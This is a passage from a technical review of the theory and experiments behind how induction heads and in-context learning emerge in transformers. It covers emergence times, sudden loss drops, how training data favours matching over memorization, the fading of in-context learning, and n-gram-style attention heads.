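A clearer record of the predecessor is useful only if the second layer already uses it, which is why β appears as a factor. While β is below 1, α grows more slowly than β. Integrating the equation shows that α stays close to β²/2 until the first layer's attention becomes sharp, so α is only about ⅛ when β is ½ and reaches ½ when β is about 1.

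Muşat and colleagues measured the emergence times for different values of N and found the predicted order and quadratic growth. But they trained only the same three numbers as in the theorem, so this confirms the calculation more than it tests whether larger models behave the same way.

### How this compares with staged training

The order is the same as in the three gradient steps of Bietti and colleagues. Nichani and colleagues could train the first layer before the second because they started with a small positive β and a finished γ, in the notation above.

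Joint training also produces the weak match that Nichani and colleagues had to assume. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, once the output weight starts to grow, this match develops from the faint signal in uniform attention.

Both β and α keep growing after they pass ½, and each speeds up the other, so the emergence order doesn't mean that one part finishes before the next begins.

### Confinement in larger transformers

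In 2026, Musat and colleagues extended the confinement result to a broad class of tasks in which the next token depends on short blocks of earlier tokens. These tasks include matching on several tokens in a row and chained lookups, where the result of one lookup becomes the query for the next. The extended result covers transformers with any number of attention layers and heads.

In the theorem, the weights combine a few simple operations. A head can check whether tokens are the same, map a token to a fixed partner, compare positions, or shift a position back by one or more steps. It can apply these operations to the original input or to any earlier head's output. If the key-query and output matrices start as combinations of these operations, they remain so throughout training.

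For two layers with one head each and matching on a single token, the space has 28 dimensions: four in the first layer, 16 in the second and eight in the output matrix. That is nine more than in Muşat and colleagues' model, and all nine come from the matrix C, which maps tokens to fixed partners. Their model had no fixed partners to learn because they used fresh vectors for every prompt. With C included, in-weights learning can take place in the same space as the induction head and compete with it.

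This proof uses permutations of the vocabulary instead of rotations, so it allows a fixed vocabulary. It still assumes orthonormal token and position vectors, merged key-query matrices, fixed value matrices, random distances between blocks, and training on the population loss.

The theorem proves that the space is invariant, meaning that weights that start inside it stay inside, but not that it attracts weights from outside. A ball rolling exactly along the crest of a ridge also stays there, but a slight push sends it down one side. Ordinary random starting weights lie outside the space, so the theorem applies to them only if the space attracts them. Musat and colleagues found experimental evidence that it does. The weights of their randomly initialized two-layer model moved into alignment with the space during training.

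A larger model could form any of several induction heads. With three layers and one head in each, the previous-token head and the matching head can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such a model from many starting points, varying how strongly layer 2 matched against the output of layer 1 and layer 3 against the output of layer 2.

The starting strength of a circuit's own match only partly predicted whether that circuit would form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its own match started out strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 was more likely to form when the match between layers 1 and 2 started out strong, even though it doesn't use that match. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both its own match and the one between layers 2 and 3 to start out strong.

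Musat and colleagues attribute this to which heads the circuits share. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 both need a previous-token head there, so progress in one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token and layer 3 to match, which conflicts with both of the others. A strong match between layers 2 and 3 could therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and make it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. The boundaries between winning circuits were sharp where the circuits competed and blurred where they cooperated. Training curves from 12 random starts appear to support this account, but it is still an interpretation of one small experiment.

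Circuits can also use more than the minimum number of components. When Musat and colleagues trained deeper models to do two lookups in a row, they found a few extra components that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

### How steady growth produces a sudden drop in the loss

Induction heads are often said to appear suddenly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, describes them emerging abruptly during training, along with sharp gains in in-context learning. Muşat and colleagues' equations show how this can happen even though every number in the model grows smoothly.

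The table gives approximate values from their equations for N = 100. The model would have a loss of 1 if it output zero.

| Time | Milestone | First-layer attention on the item (w) | Second-layer attention on the correct label (p) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | γ reaches ½ | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 9,700 | β reaches ½ | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 17,200 | α reaches ½ | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 24,700 | β reaches 3 | 25% | 1% | 0.98 |
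| 24,750 | β reaches 5 | 85% | 26% | 0.1 |

For over 99% of this time, the loss hardly changes. It then falls by about nine tenths in roughly 40 units of time. The cause is the feedback between the two attention layers. A larger β speeds up α, a larger α raises w almost exponentially, and a larger w speeds up β. If N is large, substituting α ≈ β²/2 into the equation for β gives

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2) / (2N²)

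This growth rate rises so steeply that the solution shoots up at about time 2.5N². The feedback then stops because w cannot exceed 1, but the circuit already works by then.

At 24,750, only a quarter of the attention is on the correct label, but the loss is already low. The output weight γ has temporarily risen to nearly 3, which compensates for the label's small share of attention. The larger γ also amplifies the wrong tokens, but their contribution is spread over 199 directions and adds little to the squared error.

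The table also shows that the lookup starts to work later than the formal emergence time. Muşat and colleagues define in-context learning as having emerged once all three numbers have passed ½, which happens at 17,200. The second layer's attention is still almost uniform then. Both times grow as N², so the scaling law is unaffected, but the definition would be a misleading test of what the model can do.

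In the 2023 paper *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, Reddy had already modeled an induction head with three numbers. The model sets the attention logits directly, and Reddy designed it to reproduce the sudden learning seen in a small network. Muşat and colleagues match its three numbers one for one with α, β and γ. They also derive how gradient descent changes these numbers, which Reddy's model lacked.

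*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies this question by clamping some of a network's internal activations during training, which holds them at chosen values while the rest of the network learns. If clamping one part of the circuit to its correct output changes how the other parts learn, their learning depends on that part, which the training curves alone would not show. The paper identifies three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and suggests that their interaction produces the seemingly discontinuous change. This fits the calculation above, where the loss depends on a chain of parts and stays high until all of them are reasonably strong.

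### Simpler predictions come first

The loss need not be flat while the circuit forms, because a model may learn a simpler way to make predictions in the meantime. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from random Markov chains with two or three tokens. Each sequence had its own transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

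At first the transformers gave every token the same probability. Then they learned a unigram rule, which predicts each token according to how often it has occurred in the context. Finally they switched to a bigram rule, which uses only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. For the context A B A B A B B A, the unigram rule gives B a probability of about one half, because A and B are equally common. The bigram rule gives B a probability of 0.8, because B followed all three earlier copies of A and the rule adds one to the count of each possible next token.

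The loss dropped quickly when the models found the unigram rule, fell only slightly for a long time, and then dropped again as they switched to the bigram rule. During the second drop, the first layer began attending to the previous token and the second layer to the tokens that had followed earlier matches. One-layer transformers never made this switch.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram rule helps or hinders models in learning the bigram rule. They changed the training data so that token frequencies didn't help predict the next token. The models then learned much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This suggests that the simpler rule delays learning of the better one. However, the change may also have affected how strongly the data favoured the bigram rule, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

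Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which a linear operation replaces the softmax. When training starts from uniform weights, the first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens. In the first layer, the same step mostly favours the current token and does not single out the previous one. The first layer favours the previous token most only after the second step. The second layer therefore starts to learn its role before the first, as in the work of Muşat and colleagues, although Edelman and colleagues found the evidence for this order less clear in full transformers.

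The simplified model also suggests why the unigram rule comes first. If the second layer has barely moved from its uniform start while the first layer favours the current token, the model counts tokens, which is the unigram rule. Two gradient steps can provably reach the bigram rule, but the proof requires suitable learning rates and a switch to especially informative chains for the second step.

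This analysis surprisingly predicts that, on the way to the solution, the first layer will start to favour looking back an odd number of tokens, even though only one step back is useful in the end. The signals from an even number of steps back tend to cancel, as they did for the two-letter Markov chains in the previous section. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

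When each token depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with a single head per layer did not get past the bigram stage. These models had no feedforward networks, and the single-head construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* needs such networks in order to match on several tokens.

### A plateau caused by small starting weights

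*How Transformers Get Rich* proves a similar progression for a task with two separate outputs. One is the token two places before the last, which the model can copy by position alone, and the other is the output of an induction head. Their weights in the target are r/(1 + r) and 1/(1 + r) respectively, so r measures how much the target favours the positional rule. The input is a sequence of L random Gaussian numbers.

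In this proof, the first layer trains alone until it attends only to the previous token, then stays fixed while the second layer trains. Unlike the results of Muşat and colleagues, the proof therefore doesn't explain how the two layers form together.

The second layer goes through four phases. It quickly learns most of the positional rule, cutting that part of the loss by at least 99%, while at least 99% of the induction loss remains. The induction loss then stays on a plateau, drops, and finally converges towards zero. The length of the plateau is of order

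(1 + r)² · L · log(1/σ) / w*²

where σ is the size of the starting weights and w* sets how sharply the target induction head attends. A longer sequence lengthens the plateau because it reduces the induction head's share of the initial loss. A larger r has the same effect.

The factor log(1/σ) comes from having separate query and key weights, which grow exponentially from tiny starting values. The positional rule depends on a single number that gets a sizeable gradient from the start. Reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 would double log(1/σ) and so roughly double the length of the plateau. The merged matrix of Muşat and colleagues doesn't have this delay.

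The theorem gives the same order of magnitude for the times when the drop begins and ends, so it does not by itself show that the drop is short compared with the plateau. The exponential growth makes a relatively short drop likely when σ is very small, because growing from σ to a noticeable size takes longer as σ shrinks, while growing from there to the final value takes about the same time whatever σ is.

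### A sudden change in the amount of data

The jumps described so far happen during a training run. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a jump that appears between finished models trained on different amounts of data.

Lavie and colleagues considered only the previous-token step. A single attention layer receives random sequences and has to output the preceding token at each position. In the main example, the sequences have 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. For each number of training sequences, they calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the data and a preference for small weights. They described the pattern with two numbers, the amount of attention the head spreads evenly over the sequence and the amount it puts on the previous token.

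With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the melting of ice. Both solutions exist before and after the jump, which happens when copying becomes the better one.

With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the change happens in two steps. First, the head goes from ignoring the context to spreading attention evenly over it. This is a second-order transition, in which attention rises continuously from zero but starts rising at a definite point. The predicted point is about 23 sequences, but in the experiments it was near 100. Then, as the data increase further, attention moves gradually from the whole sequence to the previous token, without another true transition. This second change is predicted at around 322 sequences.

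The softmax head skips the first step because its attention weights must sum to 1, so it spreads attention evenly before training. The jump to copying probably comes from the exponential in the softmax. With 25 tokens, a logit advantage of 0.5 raises the previous token's share of attention only from 4% to 6%, but an advantage of 2 raises it to 24%. A small advantage may not improve the predictions enough to outweigh the preference for small weights, but a larger one does.

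Lavie and colleagues checked these predictions by training separate networks with Adam, a standard optimizer, and by sampling from the probability distribution in their theory. The attention patterns agreed closely with the theory for both softmax and linear attention. All the softmax runs reached the best solution. Some linear runs did not, and the reported results exclude them.

The number of sequences needed grows roughly as L (ln L)² for softmax attention, where L is the sequence length, and as L^1.5 times the square root of the vocabulary size for linear attention. The advantage of softmax attention therefore grows with sequence length and vocabulary size, although both kinds of attention need almost the same number of sequences in the main example.

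A sharp transition as the amount of data increases is little evidence of how fast a network learns within a run. Each point on the curve of Lavie and colleagues is a finished network, so the jump at 300 sequences doesn't mean that a network trained on 400 will suddenly start copying at some step. Likewise, a rapid drop in loss within a run is little evidence of a transition in the amount of data. Muşat and colleagues train on the population loss, which corresponds to unlimited data, and the rapid drop in their model comes from feedback over time. Lavie and colleagues point out that precise formulas for emergence times can't distinguish a true phase transition from a gradual change.

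This matters for their claim that the copying ability of softmax models is intrinsically unpredictable because no observable sign precedes the transition. That may hold for someone who trains models on increasing amounts of data and looks only at the finished results. But during a single run, gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and there can be plenty of warning. In the example with N = 100, the match logit grows for more than 24,000 units of time while the loss barely changes, so anyone measuring that logit could tell that an induction head was forming before the loss dropped.

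## Which training data produce matching and which produce memorization

In most of the proofs so far, the model can find the answer only in the prompt. With ordinary text, a model can also memorize some answers. In an example from Musat and colleagues, "Turing" often follows "Alan" in books on computer science, so a language model can store the pair in its weights and predict the surname without finding an earlier mention. But sometimes the surname is "Baker", and then the model can find it only in the document. Whether training produces matching depends largely on how often memorized answers are wrong and how quickly the model can memorize them.

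### How a stored association holds back the match

Musat and colleagues put both kinds of query into the associative-recall task. Each common token has a usual partner, which the model can memorize. Rare tokens get new vectors throughout training, so the model can't store anything about them. Three numbers describe the data:

- f_r is the share of tokens that are rare.
- f_v is the share of common queries whose correct answer is not the usual partner.
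- b is the burstiness, here the average number of times that the pair answering the query occurs in the prompt.

In a two-layer model with one head per layer, only four of the 28 directions described in the previous section grew noticeably. Three are the induction head's α, β and γ. The fourth, δ, controls how strongly the output matrix maps the query token directly to its usual partner. δ works without attention, whereas α, β and γ depend on each other. Although 90% of the tokens in this run were rare, δ levelled off well before the induction head had developed much.

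Musat and colleagues then removed parts of the trained model. With only α, β and γ left, it answered 75% of queries correctly on prompts made of rare tokens, nearly as many as the full model's 77%. With only δ left, it correctly answered 99% of common queries whose partner did not appear in the prompt. The full model answered only 22% of those queries correctly, so its weights stored the associations, but the induction head's output usually outweighed them.

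The effect on training comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for each output logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one. Suppose δ is already large. If the answer to a common query is the usual partner, the model gives it a probability near 1, and almost no error remains to train α, β and γ. For a rare query, the stored association does nothing, so the gradient is the same as without it. If a common query has an unusual partner, the association favours a wrong token, but the correct token still has a low probability and the model can still gain by finding it in the prompt. Musat and colleagues prove that a stored association therefore multiplies the induction head's gradient by

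f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

which is the share of queries that memorization does not answer.

With f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.1, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the association were in place from the start and this factor applied throughout training, the induction head would take about five times as long to form. With no rare tokens and no unusual partners, the factor is zero and the match gets no gradient. With f_v = 1, the factor is 1 however common the tokens are. Common tokens therefore slow the learning of the match only when their partners are predictable. In the one-layer proof of Huang and colleagues, where the labels change with every prompt, the model even learns to match common features first.

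The formula is exact only in the limit where the vocabulary grows without bound and δ grows faster than the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof also assumes that the query's usual partner does not appear in any unrelated pair in the prompt. Random sampling does not ensure this, and the resulting error is of order n(1 − f_r)/K, where n is the number of pairs in the prompt and K is the number of common tokens. With the four pairs and 16 common tokens of the experiment above, f_r = 0.1 would make this error as large as the factor itself, about 0.2 up to an unknown constant. The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem, because its settings of f_r = 0.9 and f_v = 0 give a factor of 0.9.

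Burstiness has the opposite effect. Musat and colleagues prove that the induction head's gradient is approximately proportional to the number of matches, b, if the prompt contains many more pairs than matches. Early in training, each matching pair gets about the same small share of attention and contributes the same signal on average, while the contributions of unrelated pairs average to zero. The relative error is of order b/n because the matches also compete with each other for attention. Combining the two results gives a factor of b(f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v), so having three matches instead of one would raise the factor from 0.19 to 0.57.

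Both theorems compare gradients at given weights. They do not bound the training time or prove which solution the model will end up with.

### Burstiness and rare classes in experiments

Experiments had linked the same data properties to in-context learning four years earlier. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters that Gonon and colleagues also used. Each prompt contained eight labeled images followed by a query image. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels.

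In the bursty prompts, the query's character appeared three times among the eight labelled images, so the model could also answer by copying its label. A second character appeared three times as well, so the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. The other prompts contained randomly chosen characters, which usually did not include the query's.

To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used characters that were not in the training data. Each test prompt had four images of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they used characters from the training data with their training labels, but left the query's character out of the context.

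| Change in the training data | Observed effect on in-context learning | Closest result of Musat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of bursty prompts | Stronger | Gradient proportional to b, if matches are a small part of the prompt |
| More characters, each appearing less often | Stronger from 100 to 1,600 characters, and again at 12,800 | Factor rises with f_r, for tokens that the model can't memorize |
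| Several possible labels per character, with one used in each prompt | Stronger | Factor rises with f_v |
| More varied images of each character | Stronger | None |

Most of these changes also weakened in-weights learning, as one would expect if in-context and in-weights learning compete. But the theorems apply only loosely to the experiments. Three of the eight pairs in a bursty prompt match the query, so the matching pairs are not a small part of the prompt. The characters in the larger sets were rarer but still recurred, so the model could eventually memorize them.

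The last two rows are easy to confuse, partly because Musat and colleagues also describe f_v as variability within a class. Their formula is about answers that change, whereas Chan and colleagues kept the labels the same and varied the images, from one fixed image per character to 20 people's drawings of it. The added variety probably helped by slowing memorization, which the theorem can't capture because it assumes memorization is already complete.

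No model kept both abilities in these experiments, but one did when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the probability of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^a, so a larger exponent a makes the distribution more uneven. With a = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common characters have about 29% of the total probability. The model memorized the labels of these ten but not those of the rare characters, and it still used the context for new characters. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

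The data alone were not enough. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance on the in-context test, even after a broad search over training settings.

### Longer prompts delay the match and repetition speeds it up

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how long a model takes to find the one relevant token among T tokens. In their simplest model, the relevant token is always last, and the output is a trainable matrix times an attention-weighted average of the tokens. Each position has its own trainable logit, so attention doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

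As in the model of Muşat and colleagues, attention starts uniform and gets no useful gradient until the output weights have begun to learn. For a prompt of T tokens, each with d dimensions, the length of the initial loss plateau is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the relevant token occurs B times, T/B replaces T, so four copies cut the plateau to about a quarter. Simulations of this model matched the prediction closely. In full two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the plateau grew more slowly with prompt length, as T^0.8, and shrank with the number of copies as B^−0.8.

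Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on associative recall, which does require a match. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long, while doubling the vocabulary made it take less than twice as long. They suspect that the exponent for pairs is high because two attention layers have to learn together. The proof by Muşat and colleagues supports this explanation, because uniform attention in each layer contributes a factor of 1/N, and the two factors together give an emergence time of order N².

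The match formed up to four times faster when the query token recurred within a training prompt, and up to twice as fast when a few tokens served as the query more often across training prompts. These figures come from tests on data without repetition, so they don't simply reflect easier prompts.

Repetition across prompts is consistent with the theorem about stored associations. It makes some tokens more common, but a frequent query in associative recall has no fixed answer to memorize, which corresponds to f_v = 1. The simple model suggests why such repetition helps. If a particular vector is the relevant token in a fraction p of prompts, the output matrix quickly learns to handle that vector, and attention to the relevant position then improves for all prompts. The plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), or about 1.8 for p = 0.2 and d = 64.

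Too much repetition led to overfitting. If the query's pair occurs at least twice in a prompt, the model can output the most frequent value without comparing tokens, but this rule fails when each pair occurs once. Chan and colleagues' prompts block this shortcut by also repeating a second character. More burstiness therefore favours matching only if the model can't also find the answer by counting.

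### Matching or copying from a fixed position

A model can also learn where the answer usually is instead of matching tokens. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this happens in sequences where a trigger token appears twice. The model has to output the token that followed the first trigger. In each training sequence, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger.

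If ℓ is always 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A head that attends from position 9 to position 5 makes no errors in training. It fails on a test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, because the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer is at position 3. An induction head predicts the answer correctly in both the training sequences and this test sequence.

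Kawata and colleagues prove which solution emerges in a one-layer model where each token's vector already includes the previous token. All weights start at zero. Training applies one large gradient step to the value matrix, then one to the key-query matrix. The second step strengthens both the positional links and the token match, and their relative strength depends on the distribution of ℓ.

Let q_ℓ be the probability of each ℓ. Attention starts uniform over about 2ℓ tokens, so a sequence with gap ℓ contributes a signal proportional to 1/ℓ. The positional links differ for each ℓ, and the strongest has a strength of about max(q_ℓ/ℓ). The match is the same for every ℓ, so its contributions add up to Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ). The important quantity is the ratio

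R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

With M possible triggers, the match signal splits among them while the positional signal doesn't, so Kawata and colleagues find a threshold for R of order 1/M. The model gives the correct answer for all trigger positions within the length limit if R is below a small enough multiple of 1/M, but fails for some of them if R is above a larger multiple. The proof covers the population loss and a sufficiently large finite sample.

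If ℓ is always 3, R = 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. In an experiment with two triggers, the positional link from 9 to 5 dominated when ℓ was always 3, and the match dominated when ℓ varied over the wider range.

Longer gaps also reduce R, often more efficiently than a wider range of gaps. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 0.1. If all gaps are equally likely and the shortest is 1, the range has to extend beyond 12,000 for R to reach the threshold. If the shortest is 10, a range up to 26 is enough.

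More triggers make matching harder here, whereas more characters favoured it in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. In those experiments, matching competed with memorizing a label for each character, so a larger set gave the model more to memorize. Here it competes with a positional link that works for every trigger, so extra triggers weaken only the match. Data diversity helps matching when it makes the competing solution less useful, which the number of distinct tokens doesn't measure.

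The theorem covers new positions but not new triggers, because the learned match is a sum of separate terms for the triggers seen in training. It also does not explain how a first layer learns to record predecessors. But Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on a single trigger, training all its weights together. A wider range of gaps again improved accuracy on new arrangements, although the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

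### When a learned match fades

A model that has learned to match may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the character task with only bursty prompts, for up to 50 million steps instead of the earlier 500,000. In-context learning emerged and then faded while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. Every training prompt contained a match, so the model could have solved the whole task without memorizing anything.

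Memorization is therefore not always quicker to learn than matching. It came first in the experiment of Musat and colleagues, but their model had to memorize partners for only 16 tokens with orthonormal vectors, while this one had 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each.

With more characters, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. For a fixed total of 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved it better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. Making character frequencies uneven with an exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the decline, but with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never emerged. Deeper models did not consistently retain in-context learning for longer. A penalty on large weights appeared to prevent the decline.

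Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the strategy that replaces matching in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer. Each prompt had two labelled images and a query. The final strategy combined memory with context. The model used its memory of the query character's label to find that label in the prompt, then copied it. The label had to be in the prompt, but it didn't have to be next to a matching image.

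During this switch, the induction heads in the second layer barely changed, while the heads in the first layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, in-context learning still rose and fell almost as before, except at the very beginning. When they froze the first part of the model, the model's behaviour stopped changing. A second-layer head can therefore keep the same weights while the circuit around it changes from matching to recall.

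The shared second layer also helps the match to form. Singh and colleagues trained a new model on prompts whose labels changed every time, so that only matching could work, and it stalled for a long time. With the final second-layer weights from the standard run, it learned quickly. Second-layer weights from a model trained only on the later strategy could also help, but only if taken from the middle of its training. Once that strategy had fully formed, switching to the standard prompts did not make the match emerge. This fits the reasoning behind the gradient theorem, since a strategy that already answers the queries leaves little error for learning another.

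In-context learning lasted when one of the labelled images was identical to the query image, both in the small model and in a 12-layer one. Varied drawings therefore slow memorization, which gives matching time to form, but they also make matching less reliable than a stored label in the long run.

The matching proofs described so far do not derive these conditions for fading and persistence, which are only observations. Singh and colleagues reproduce the fading in a toy model, but the model's loss function favors the later strategy in the long run by construction.

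Fading also occurs without induction heads. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never learns an induction head. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) derives a similar effect for kernel regression, which has no attention and compares whole prompts by a fixed measure of similarity. The prompts are linear regression problems whose coefficients come from a fixed pool of training tasks.

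As the number of training prompts grows, the method learns more complicated polynomial functions of the prompt. Degree-three polynomials come close to ordinary regression, which works for new tasks. Higher-degree terms then pull the predictions towards the nearest task in the pool, and the error on new tasks rises again. The theory describes models trained on different amounts of data rather than one model over time, and it concerns memorized tasks rather than memorized token pairs. Still, a prediction based on the theory held for transformers. Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorization by removing the statistical details of the pool that the higher-degree terms rely on, without changing the number of tasks.

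## Tasks where trained attention spreads instead of picking one match

Attending to a single match works well when that match gives the exact answer. In Huang and colleagues' task, every copy of the query's feature carries the same label, so one copy gives as much information as many. But if each match gives only a noisy estimate of the answer, a head that averages over several matches will usually make a smaller error than one that relies on a single match.

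Suppose each attended token carries the right answer plus an independent error of variance v. The error in the head's output then has variance

v · Σ αᵢ²

For attention spread evenly over n tokens, this is v/n, so 1/Σαᵢ² is the effective number of tokens the head averages over. It equals 1 when all the attention is on one token.

### Averaging over every match

In a Markov chain, the current token determines only the probabilities of the next one. Each earlier occurrence of the query token therefore has a follower drawn from the same distribution, which is the one the model needs to estimate. No follower is more informative than another, so an even average has the smallest variance. Nichani and colleagues write the output of an ideal induction head as a ratio of counts:

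estimated probability of s = (times that s followed the query token) / (times that any token followed it)

Take the sequence

A B A C B A B C A B A C A

The query token is the last A. The tokens after the five earlier As are B, C, B, B and C, in that order. The head gives each of these five tokens a fifth of its attention, so it predicts B with probability 0.6, C with 0.4 and A with 0. A head that used only the latest match would predict C with probability 1.

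The total weight on the followers is still 1, so this head concentrates in the sense that most of the theorems use. But as the context grows, the weight on each follower shrinks towards zero while the estimate approaches the true probabilities.

The estimate of zero for A is a weakness because five observations can't rule A out, and the cross-entropy loss is infinite if A comes next. The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained learned a bigram rule that avoids this by adding one to each count, which gives 4/8 for B, 3/8 for C and 1/8 for A. This is the best prediction if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance.

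### N-gram heads

*In-Context Language Learning* found the same averaging in a harder task. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a new artificial language, generated by a random machine with up to 12 hidden states. Each state allowed at most four different next symbols. A model could in principle infer the machine's states from the prompt.

The eight-layer transformer's head for matching pairs, described earlier, appeared to do something simpler, since it did not favour symbols that the machine had produced from the same hidden state. An idealized n-gram head gives equal weight to every position whose n preceding tokens match the latest n tokens, and none to the others.

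The transformers' predictions also resembled those made by counting. The paper compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a trigram model, which predicts from the last two symbols, 0.31 from those of an algorithm for inferring the machine, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to a bigram model's than to a trigram model's.

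The closest match to the 12-layer transformer, at 0.16, was a small network that learned to combine three sets of next-symbol frequencies: overall, after the last symbol, and after the last two. The transformer therefore probably mixes evidence from matches of different lengths.

Small networks trained to read the models' activations recovered the relative frequencies of pairs and triples more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but this advantage did not hold for raw counts. Softmax averaging would explain this, because it divides by the number of matches and so loses the count.

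N-gram heads also help outside artificial languages. Adding fixed n-gram heads to language models with 340 million parameters reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by up to 6.7%.

### Giving partial matches some weight

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a single matching head can combine matches of different lengths. In their data, each token depends on the previous k, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. Their two-layer construction has k heads in the first layer, each copying the token at a different distance. The second layer has one head, whose logit for position i is

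ℓᵢ = Σ βᵣ · 1{the token r places before i matches the token r places before the one to be predicted}

where the sum runs over the distances r from 1 to k. If all the βᵣ equal β, each additional matching token multiplies a position's attention by e^β. Partial matches count, even if the matching tokens are not next to each other.

In the same sequence with k = 2, the latest pair is C A, which occurs once earlier, followed by B. Of the other positions that follow a pair, four follow a pair with one matching letter and six follow a pair with none. With e^β = 4, the exact match has a weight of 16, each partial match 4, and each of the rest 1. The table shows the resulting predictions for several values of e^β.

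| e^β | Attention on the exact match | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With e^β = 1, the head only counts letters. With no limit on β, it is certain of B after a single observation.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this estimator is a mixture of n-gram-like models. If Kⱼ counts the matches on j chosen tokens, summed over all ways to choose them, then the patterns of size j receive a share of the mixture proportional to

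(e^β − 1)ʲ · Kⱼ

With e^β = 4, the attention head in the example gives 29% of the weight to overall letter frequencies, 47% to single-letter patterns and 24% to the full pair. These proportions depend on the context, unlike those in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which older language models often used to mix n-gram models in fixed proportions. If the pair C A had never occurred before, its share would be zero and all the weight would go to the shorter patterns.

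A special token at the start of the text can also smooth the estimate. If it has a fixed logit and a value vector that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, attending to it adds the same amount to every count. In the example with single-letter matches, a start token with three times the weight of each match produces exactly the probabilities 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

These results show that suitable weights exist. D'Angelo and colleagues leave the best values of β as an open question and do not prove that training finds such weights. Instead, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences with five tokens and k = 2.

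In one version of the data, the probabilities after different pairs were unrelated, so partial matches were uninformative about the answer. Models without a start token still attended to them because this kept the predictions away from 0 and 1. Models with a start token used that token for this purpose and otherwise attended to exact matches.

In the other version, pairs with the same most recent token had similar probabilities. Here the models attended to partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to matches on the most recent token than on the older one. A version of the construction with two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, predicted as well as the fully trained transformers.

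Partial matches matter less as exact ones become more common. For five tokens and k = 2, D'Angelo and colleagues' approximate formula for imitating add-one smoothing gives β ≈ 2.0 in a context of 64 tokens and β ≈ 4.4 in one of 1,000. Matching should therefore be sharper in longer contexts, even apart from the dilution described earlier.

### Dividing attention among possible sources

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on just one of the previous m tokens, a hidden source chosen at random. A fixed table π gives the probability of each possible next token given its source. The model can store π in its weights, but the probability λ_g that the source is g places back changes with every sequence, so the model has to estimate it from the context.

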